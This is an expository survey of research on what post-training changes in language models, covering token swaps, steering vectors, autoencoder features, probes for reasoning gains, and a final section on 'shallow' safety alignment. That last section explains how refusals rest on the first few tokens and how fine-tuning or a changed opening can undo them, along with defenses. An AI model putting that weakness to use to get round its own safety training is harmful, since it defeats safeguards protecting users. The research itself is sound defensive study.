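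## Swapping single tokens between the base and the trained model

A prefill changes only the start of a response, so it can't test the choices a model makes hundreds of tokens later. To study these later choices, researchers run the base and trained models on the same text, find where their next tokens would differ, and let one model choose the token at those positions in the other's response. If a few tokens from the trained model raise the base model's score to the trained model's level, the gain comes from those tokens and their effect on the rest of the response.

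### URIAL and the tokens that alignment changed

Token-by-token comparison began with the debate about superficial alignment. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. That choice ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words used in refusals. In one reply, the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", was also the base model's first choice. The two models differed less as a reply went on.

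Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior without training. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three example exchanges. The example replies are written in the style of a chat assistant, with a friendly restatement of the question, a list and a closing summary. OpenAI's models rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to its RLHF version's 4.47. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its supervised fine-tuned version's 4.44.

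The six qualities included clarity and engagement, so some of these gains may be style effects. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models stayed weak at mathematics and code, and wrote that such tasks may still need training. In their token comparison, as in much of the later work, the base model always had the chat model's text to continue, so its agreement on "Chihuahua" doesn't show that it would have reached that word from its own opening. A word can also look purely stylistic and still determine what comes next, as "Okay" did for Olmo.

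### Measuring the difference at each token

Ranks ignore how strongly a model prefers one token to another. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured the whole difference for Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained from it by RLVR. Let p be the base model's probability for a possible next token, q the trained model's, and m the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

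JS = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if the models agree completely and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no likely token in common. Suppose there are only two candidates. If the base model gives them 90% and 10% and the trained model reverses that, the divergence is 0.37. If the base model gives them 60% and 40% and the trained model reverses that, it is only 0.02, although the first choice has changed.

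In the trained models' responses to the 2024 AIME, divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO allows larger upward changes in a token's probability and has no penalty for moving away from the base model, which probably explains some of the difference. The DAPO model was also the stronger of the two. The average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses were much less regular, with large differences scattered throughout.

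Meng and colleagues ignored unlikely tokens when they computed these figures, as their sampling software did. The divergence is therefore exactly zero wherever both models give the same token more than 70% probability. But the pattern was similar when they used the full probabilities. Not all post-training produces this pattern, since a copy fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 differed from the base model at many more positions.

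RLVR also rarely promoted tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%.

### Exchanging tokens in both directions

To test whether these differences affect accuracy, Meng and colleagues swap individual tokens between the models during generation. The base model generates a response, but wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, they sample the next token from the trained model instead. After a set number of swaps, the base model generates the rest. In the reverse test, the trained model generates the response and the base model supplies the replacement tokens. Each cell below gives the share and number of tokens changed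 per response, then the score before and after the swaps.

| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens in base model's responses | Base model's tokens in trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% (38): 8.2 to over 25 | 5.0% (29): 25.5 to under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.5% (13): 5.3 to over 14 | 4.7% (31): 12.7 to under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280): 8.2 to over 44 | 10.1% (173): 44.8 to under 8.5 |
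| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% (230): 5 to over 33 | 9.9% (181): 32 to under 4.5 |

The counts leave out interruptions where both models picked the same token. Including them raises the 3.9% in the first row to 7.6%. Scores changed gradually as the number of interruptions grew, so the gain doesn't depend on one decisive token that all responses share.

With a low enough threshold, the exchange is bound to recover the gain. Meng and colleagues prove this for a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). If the trained model takes over wherever the KL exceeds ε, then

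KL(mixed model, trained model) ≤ ε × average number of tokens left alone

because the positions where it takes over add nothing to the total and each of the others adds at most ε. At ε = 0 the mixed model simply is the trained model. Reaching the trained model's score is therefore not the surprising part. The finding is how few tokens it takes, and that needs a comparison with tokens replaced at random.

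*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from Alibaba, makes that comparison. Random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly than targeted replacement. The best rule replaced the base model's token when log q − log p was strongly negative, meaning that training had made the token much less likely. This rule matched the trained models with about 10% of tokens replaced.

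The reverse swap, which puts the base model's tokens into the trained model's output, is harder to interpret because the interruption could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to what the model learned in training. On the 2025 AIME, the interrupted SimpleRL model scored below the base model's 5.3%, which suggests that mixing the two models' tokens lowers the score somewhat by itself.

### A 4% replacement on AIME

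Zhang and colleagues found that a one-word opening recovered about a third of an AIME gain, then investigated the source of the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per response. Their rule for replacing tokens has no threshold.

1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and software finds each model's most probable next token.
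2. If the two tokens differ, the trained model's token goes into the response.
3. If they are the same, software samples the next token from the base model as usual.

The base model solved 10.00% of problems on a single attempt and the trained model 19.32%. With the replacements, the base model reached 18.44%, a recovery rate of 90.5% (95% interval 77% to 109%). About 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per response, came from the trained model. They affected much more of the response than the positions they filled, since the average length grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly that of the trained model.

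One problem from the 2025 exam is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into two brackets, which give families of 51 and 67 pairs. In one response, the base model had added these to get 118 and was about to start a new section when its next token was replaced with the trained model's, "Wait". The response continued with a check for overlap, which showed that (0, 0) belongs to both families, and ended with the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check itself, yet it never answered 117 in 16 attempts without replacements. With replacements, it did so in 10 of 16.

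Every response with replacements began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues separated that word from the later choices.

| Setup | Solved on one attempt | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | – |
| Opening "Alright" only | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
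| Trained model | 19.32% | – |

The later replacements added 5.2 points beyond the gain from replacing the opening (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). Removing randomness at uncertain moments accounts for 1.5 of those points (third row), and the other 3.7 depend on using the trained model's choice.

### Inserting "Wait" by rule

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. To test whether the word itself improves the score, Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for inserting it without running the trained model. One rule forced "Wait" where the base model started a new section heading right after a formula, much as in the example above, and the score fell to 4.48%. A similar rule for "Re", the beginning of words like "Re-examining", gave 4.32%, and both rules together gave 2.29%. Making "Re" more probable without forcing it left the score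 at about 8.5%, within the normal variation between runs.

Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong. The frequency of the word therefore explains the gain poorly. A section heading often marks an ordinary transition, and inserting "Wait" there can derail reasoning that was going well.

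Most replacements were also much plainer than "Wait". Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 of them, from successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re". Some changes, such as "perhaps" to "maybe", look harmless, so the share of choices that matter may be well below 4%. But nobody has tested the replacements one at a time, and even a harmless-looking word can change the rest of a response.

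### Sharpening the base model

Perhaps the trained model is just a more decisive version of the base model. Power sampling tests this by favoring whole responses that the base model already finds probable:

new probability of a response ∝ (base probability)⁴

A response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Listing every possible response is impossible, so the software writes a response in blocks, repeatedly proposes rewrites, and accepts or rejects each one according to its probability.

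Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three models, while token replacement recovered 87% to 107%. Power sampling brought no consistent benefit on AIME. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised the score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most probable token gave 13.3%.

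The method had trouble with long responses. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a better sampler or a higher token limit might improve the results. Karan and Du, who introduced power sampling in 2025, had reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500. The result is also not evidence against elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, because their formula favors responses that earn reward, and the base model's most probable responses to hard problems are often wrong.

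### Why "Alright" recovered so little

Wang and colleagues' fixed openings recovered nearly all of the MATH-500 gain, compared with 35% of the AIME gain recovered here. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

- Difficulty is one. Wang and colleagues' own opening for Olmo-3-7B also recovered much less of the gain on AIME than on MATH-500.
- The model matters too. Even on MATH-500, a shared opening accounted for less of the gain in Qwen3-4B than in Qwen3-14B.
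- The token limit here was about a quarter of the one in the other study. Good openings tend to lengthen responses, and the trained model had practised finishing in time while the base model had not.

The percentage also depends on how strong the trained model is. The trained Qwen3-14B that its base model matched on AIME was a fairly modest baseline. Zhang and colleagues' 4B model, trained on a larger set of about 17,000 problems, scored 23.1% on the 2024 AIME, not far below that 14B model. A single word is likely to recover a smaller share of the gain when the trained model has improved more.

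The 35% figure is imprecise. The base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and extending the opening to "Alright, I" cut the recovery rate to 17%. Some of the effect may come from the chat template. "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant" in 43% of responses, which suggests that the base model was continuing the template instead of answering. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their individual contributions are unknown.

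### Training only at uncertain positions

If RLVR changes a few choices at moments of uncertainty, it might be enough to train there. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, built a method called ReasonMaxxer on this idea. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. They then mark the positions where its next-token entropy was high and train a small set of extra weights to minimise

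loss = −average of A × log p(token) at marked positions + 0.2 × average KL from the base model elsewhere

where A is the response's advantage. The first term makes the choices in correct responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely. The second holds the rest of the model's behavior in place.

This method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500 for about $4 of computing. The SimpleRL version scored 49.6%. A 7B model rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, which is between the scores of two versions trained with reinforcement learning (65.6% and 73.2%). Training the 1.5B model only on correct responses gave 39.8%, so learning from failures contributed about half the gain.

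The method keeps the reward for correct answers and the same advantage formula as GRPO, although Akgül and colleagues call it free of reinforcement learning. It drops the repeated generation of new responses as the model improves. Their experiments vary the entropy threshold but don't include a version trained on every token, so they can't show that the method needs little compute because it trains only at uncertain positions.

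Akgül and colleagues may also have underestimated their comparison models. SimpleRL's 32B model gets 6.7% on the 2024 AIME in their study and 25.5% in *Sparse but Critical*. They gave each base model and its trained versions the same prompt, and a trained model can do badly with a prompt it wasn't trained with. Underestimating the trained models would make a substitute for them look better than it is.

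Their own replacement experiment reproduced the trained models' scores exactly, but it had to, because both models always took their most probable token and replacing every disagreement therefore yields the trained model's response word for word. A more informative version used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the two disagreed. It changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens across the four pairs, and it matched the trained model for one pair and came close for another. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very well where the models diverge, but none of their rules based on the base model alone could supply the right token.

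### Choosing between options as a skill

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RLVR teaches "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". There is a good case for this, since the base model wrote about 96% of a successful response and most tokens borrowed from the trained model were already among the base model's leading candidates. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and their trained model solved 61.4%, so training did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in that many attempts.

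But a short list of options doesn't make the choice easy. A passenger who knows the city can get a lost driver home by speaking up at a few junctions. The driver could have taken every one of those turns, and still didn't know the way. Likewise, suppose a solution needs a particular token at 20 points and the base model gives each a 30% chance. It will get all 20 right about once in 29 billion attempts, though no single choice is unusual. (Real problems have many routes to the answer, so the odds are rarely this bad.)

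A few tokens can also carry a lot of information. If each of 250 replacements picks one of two plausible tokens, they can convey up to 250 bits. An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10 bits. The small share of replaced tokens therefore puts no useful limit on how much help the base model received.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, provide the best evidence for this reading, although they favor the view that base models already have much of the ability. They let Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, supply some of the tokens in the answers of a base model with only 0.6 billion weights. When about 13% of tokens came from the larger model, the small model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%. The reasoning version of the small model scored 43.4% without help. On the 2024 AIME, the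 larger model's help raised the share of problems the base model solved at least once in eight attempts from 3.3% to 70%.

The choice of positions mattered here as well, since replacing 25% of tokens at random gave an average of only 26.4%. But the larger model probably contributed ability that the 0.6B model lacked. If sparse replacement can import ability from a model 13 times the size, then sparse replacement between a base model and its trained version can't show that the base model already had the ability.

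Evidence from training also suggests that RLVR does more than simply reorder likely options. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked clearly worse when the sampler excluded the least likely tokens, the last 5% of probability at each step. Rare tokens evidently matter during training, even if few of them remain rare in the finished model.

When swaps raise the base model's score, the trained model supplies every replacement token and usually helps decide where it goes. These tokens depend on the problem and on everything written so far, so they can carry information about the solution, unlike a fixed opening such as "Okay". The 90.5% recovery rate therefore shows that the gain comes from particular token choices, but not that the base model could have made them, and it doesn't count as elicitation under the definition used for prompts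 and openings. To credit the base model with the skill, researchers would need to get the right choices from it without a trained model supplying tokens, for example by strengthening features already present in its internal activity.

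## Looking for the change inside the model

At each position in the text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers reads and adds to in turn. An output layer turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. Two models can do nearly the same computation and still write different tokens, so researchers have begun to examine the activations for signs that training improved the computation and not only the output.

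### Retraining only the output layer

If post-training only changed which words a model prefers, changing the output layer should be enough to reproduce it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this on Llama 2. The output layer multiplies the final activations h by a matrix W:

scores = W × h

They kept every earlier layer of the base model fixed and trained a correction to W to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat version's. They call what the correction learns superficial knowledge. These are the shares of the chat version's gains that it recovers.

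| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 53% | 62% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 94% | 67% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 100% | 100% |
| Declining harmful requests | 100% | 100% |

The share for mathematics was smaller in other model families, at about 25% for a Mistral model and 38% for a Qwen one.

One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the correction, it began with "To find" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat version got the sum right.

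The example shows why "superficial" is a misleading name for the correction's effect in mathematics. The correction can only favour some words over others, but it replaced a wrong method with a right one because the base model continued from each word the correction changed. Much of the recovered gain is therefore probably elicitation. Some is also format gain, since the grader took the last number in each reply as the answer. In another example, the base model's reply ran on into a list of hints and ended with an unrelated 3, which the grader took as its answer.

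A second experiment supports the elicitation reading. Chen and colleagues trained a similar correction on the 7B models, with only the scores of the most likely tokens as input, and applied it to the 13B base model. GSM8K accuracy rose by 10.2 points, compared with 7.4 points for the 7B model. A correction learned from the smaller model is unlikely to supply better arithmetic than that model had, so the larger gain presumably came from abilities the 13B model already had.

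Reinforcement learning can also work partly through the output layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RLVR to train a single vector, which they added to the activations after the last layer. This closed more than half the gap between the original model and full training on six mathematics tests. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first token. Starting the response with "To" instead of using the vector raised scores by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the last-layer vector closed a modest part of the gap.

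A vector one layer earlier did better in both models. In Qwen it also promoted line breaks, Python comment markers and words such as "calculations", so the first token does not account for the whole effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained a vector at every layer and matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. It concluded that such training amplifies skills the base model already has. That may be right, but the small size of the change doesn't prove it, because the vectors were trained with rewards for correct answers and a few well-chosen numbers can add new skills.

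### Features for step breaks and answer tags

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where nearly all the z values are zero. Each direction d is called a feature, and researchers usually name it by looking at the text on which its z is large. They can then test the name by steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model writes.

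Autoencoders trained separately on different stages of a model's training produce dictionaries that can't easily be compared. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a single autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, covering 600 training steps of GRPO. Only about ten of the autoencoder's 12,288 features changed substantially. The features that grew were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that shrank were active on units, connecting phrases and the people or objects in a problem. The largest changes were in the last layers.

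They then steered the original model, from before this GRPO run, by adding the directions that had grown. Both the training reward and strict scoring required the answer to be inside tags or a box.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Replies with the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

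Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence of elicitation. They don't show how they calculated the figure, and the strict scores in the table would give 114%. More importantly, most of the gain that steering recovered was in format. The strict score is roughly the lenient score times the share of replies in the required format. If steering had raised that share to 60% without improving any answers, the strict score would have reached about 16.5%. The lenient scores rose by only 5.8 points with steering and 3.3 with training, and each has a 95% interval of about eight points either way.

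In one example, both the original and the trained model worked out that the answer was 7, but only the trained model put it inside tags. Steering in random directions didn't produce the same peak, so the chosen features do seem to control the format. The steering strength has to be right, though, since doubling it reduced the strict score to zero.

Longer training also improved the answers. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was shrinking. When the researchers continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. The strict score rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, so better answers account for less than a third of that rise. But about 86% of the growth in the amplified features came in the first 50 steps, while the features associated with reasoning changed later.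 Researchers who stop training early will therefore see mostly changes in format.

It is harder to tell whether those better answers reflect elicitation or new competence. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that it got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples. Worked examples in the prompt also recovered 97% of a GSM8K gain. They recovered only 36% on the harder MATH-500, so more of that gain may come from something prompting doesn't elicit.

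The same study identified a small set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. Yet forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gap between the models. These features normally stay active throughout a calculation in the trained model but fade in the original one. Steering the model by a fixed amount probably can't reproduce activity that has to vary with the problem, so a failed steering experiment doesn't show that the original model lacks the ability.

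These causal results come from a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the same tests were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion. The autoencoder also leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. Its measurements of change come from the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, so they would miss a change that appears only midway through a solution.

### Why autoencoders tend to find cue words

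Autoencoders may also be better at finding formatting than reasoning. Training penalises them for using many features at once. A word such as "wait" looks much the same each time, so one feature can represent it with little penalty. A way of reasoning can be worded in many different ways, so representing it takes small contributions from many features, which the penalty tends to remove.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) derived this effect in a simplified mathematical model and then tested real features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became clearly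 more active, although the text still contained no reasoning.

A language model then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and it paraphrased real reasoning in ways that didn't. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is demanding because a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to wording would fail it. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's reasoning may be spread across many features, none of which would pass alone.

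This weakens any claim about reasoning that depends on a feature's name. The evidence for the formatting features in the Qwen study is stronger, because adding them did change the format. But finding no reasoning features among the largest changes is weak evidence that reasoning stayed the same, because autoencoders are poor at isolating reasoning.

### Probes for planted mistakes

Researchers can choose a property in advance and train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect it in the activations, instead of searching for features and naming them afterwards. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, did this for arithmetic mistakes. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR, and GSM8K problems that the model had solved. They planted an error in an early step of each solution by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator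 or changing the size of a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, and they applied the main probe to its activations at a later number that depended on the faulty step.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faulty example than to a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the error of adding 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend, and it varied even less for the other two errors. A different probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance at the reasoning steps. Training had evidently changed the model's activations at the final answer, but this method found little change at the reasoning steps.

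Over the same period, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The rise in pass@256 is three more problems out of 128, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could solve anything new.

The title's claim is much stronger than this evidence can support. The earliest checkpoint already had 200 steps of RLVR, and in the Qwen study most of the feature growth was over by step 50, so the main change may have happened before the first probe. The gain was also only 3.3 points, which leaves little for an internal change to explain. Even a much clearer representation of mistakes might barely have raised the probes' scores, which averaged 0.98 at one of the middle layers in a follow-up with more examples.

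Noticing a planted error is also a narrow skill. A model could get better at choosing a method, or at acting on an error it already represents, without any change in how easily a probe detects the error. Bangera and Gupta limit their finding to one model and one task. Within those limits, it's useful evidence that RLVR can raise accuracy without making planted errors easier for a probe to detect.

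### Steering the base model at chosen moments

Adding the same vectors everywhere did little to improve arithmetic in the Qwen study. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid that can add different vectors at different moments.

1. An autoencoder with a deliberately small dictionary sorts the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 50 types, such as calculating or restating the problem.
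2. For each type, the researchers train a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the trained model did.
3. The base model writes the response while the trained model reads along, and the trained model's activations determine which vector to add and when.

The best result in the first version of the paper came from steering Qwen2.5-32B with the help of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.4%, the steered hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. The hybrid closed 91% of the gap between the base model and QwQ, with about 12% of tokens steered.

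A single general vector, which captured the trained model's fuller and more explanatory style, produced most of that improvement, raising the score to 76.8% by itself. Adding the specific vectors at random gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. Adding the correct vectors at the correct times raised the score 7.6 points above the general vector's 76.8%.

The 2026 revision of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of models, grouped by training method. The hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while this kind of fine-tuning adds new ones. This is consistent with Wang and Heckel's control, in which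 the distilled models kept their lead. The low recovery rate for the fine-tuned models could also mean that a handful of vectors is too crude for them.

The 76% figure is less certain than the contrast between the two groups. In the revised experiments, the trained models were told to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids were only asked to answer the question. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap without steering. The hybrid also shares a weakness with the token swaps, because the trained model still supplies the timing, which may be what training taught.

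Even a direction that exists in the base model may have no effect on the related behavior there. In 2025, Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that is related to backtracking, which means writing "Wait" and reconsidering. Adding it to a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. They conclude that the fine-tuning repurposed an existing direction. The base model had part of what backtracking requires, but the rest of the network had to learn to respond to that direction.

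## Safety training and the opening of a refusal

The first few words of a refusal usually contain the whole decision, whereas in mathematics an opening such as "Okay" can improve an answer but the model still has to work it out. A model that starts with "I cannot" on every dangerous request will get an excellent safety score, whether its refusals depend on what each request means or only on certain words appearing in it. To distinguish the two, an evaluation needs to include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and its grader needs to assess more than the opening.

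### Stock phrases and content judges

The simplest grader counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method takes little compute and suits models that refuse in a fixed way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

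The alternative is a content judge, usually another language model, which reads the request and the full reply. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each reply was harmful. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately.

Phrase matching can overcount refusals. When Qi and colleagues made the base model Llama-2-7B begin its replies with "I apologize", GPT-4 still judged 14.4% of them harmful, though a phrase matcher would have counted every reply as a refusal. The same error occurs on harmless requests. When Wang and colleagues made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its replies to them with "I'm sorry", WildGuard classified about 11% as non-refusals.

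Phrase matching can also miss refusals. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model's response starts with reasoning about what the user wants, calls it "a serious and illegal question", and then refuses. A matcher that checks only the first words would record this as compliance. Safety training can therefore produce a format gain. If a base model declines requests in varied wording and training teaches it the stock phrases the matcher looks for, the measured refusal rate rises even if the model declines no more requests.

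### A change in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tested how much of a chat model's safety a base model could reproduce if its reply began with a refusal. These are the percentages of replies to HEx-PHI that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

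Without a supplied opening, the post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma scored 0% and 2.1%, respectively. The longest opening therefore has a recovery rate of 97% for Llama and 101% for Gemma. Qi and colleagues point out that text that starts as a refusal normally continues as one, a pattern the base models would have learned in pretraining.

These recovery rates are similar to those for mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about ability. Unlike "Okay", the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" already states the decision to refuse, which is always right on a test containing only harmful requests. The result shows that a base model can finish a refusal, but not whether it can tell when to refuse.

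Qi and colleagues then checked whether real safety training had taken this shortcut. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmful answer and compared the base and post-trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was much larger in the first few tokens than later on. Changing the first few tokens is enough to produce a good score, because the probability of a reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 in the base model, which gives the harmful reply a probability of 40%. If training lowers the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the reply's probability falls to 0.05%.

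Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example replies don't normally start on a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. RLHF trains the model on its own replies, and once the model refuses from the first word, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise. Qi and colleagues call this kind of safety shallow because it depends on the opening and can fail when a reply begins differently.

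But a model that assessed requests carefully would also show its decision in the first few words, so a change concentrated there doesn't prove that the model lacks judgement. To respond with an apology only when a request is harmful, the model must somehow distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. HEx-PHI can't test whether it does because it contains no harmless requests.

### Protecting the opening and training beyond it

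Fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data had nothing to do with dangerous requests. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a limit on how far the opening tokens could change. Each token's contribution to an update is multiplied by

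weight = 2 × σ(β × (log p_old − log p_new))

where p_old is the token's probability in the original chat model, p_new is its current probability, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has doubled in probability, its weight is 0.40 at the second to fifth positions but still 0.97 later in the reply.

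With this limit, the rate of harmful replies rose only to 3.2%, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same (50.1 against 51.7 on a measure of word overlap). This is better evidence for the importance of the opening than the KL comparison, because the researchers changed how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of the first tokens, and the safety score changed with it. When they fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K, however, the limit lowered its accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Summarisation training barely affected Gemma's safety even without the limit, so the problem also depends on the model.

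Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect of safety training deeper into the reply. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often mid-sentence. To keep the chat model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers.

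After this training, the model differed from the base model much more at later positions. Sampling replies under many different settings had drawn harmful content from the original chat model for 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests, and this fell to 11.3% after the training. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests, so that small drop can't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

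*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar change with a different method. It compared ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, with a version that introduces the training in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The unsafe replies came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the result shows that the effect reaches deeper into familiar replies, but not that the model would recognise unfamiliar harms.

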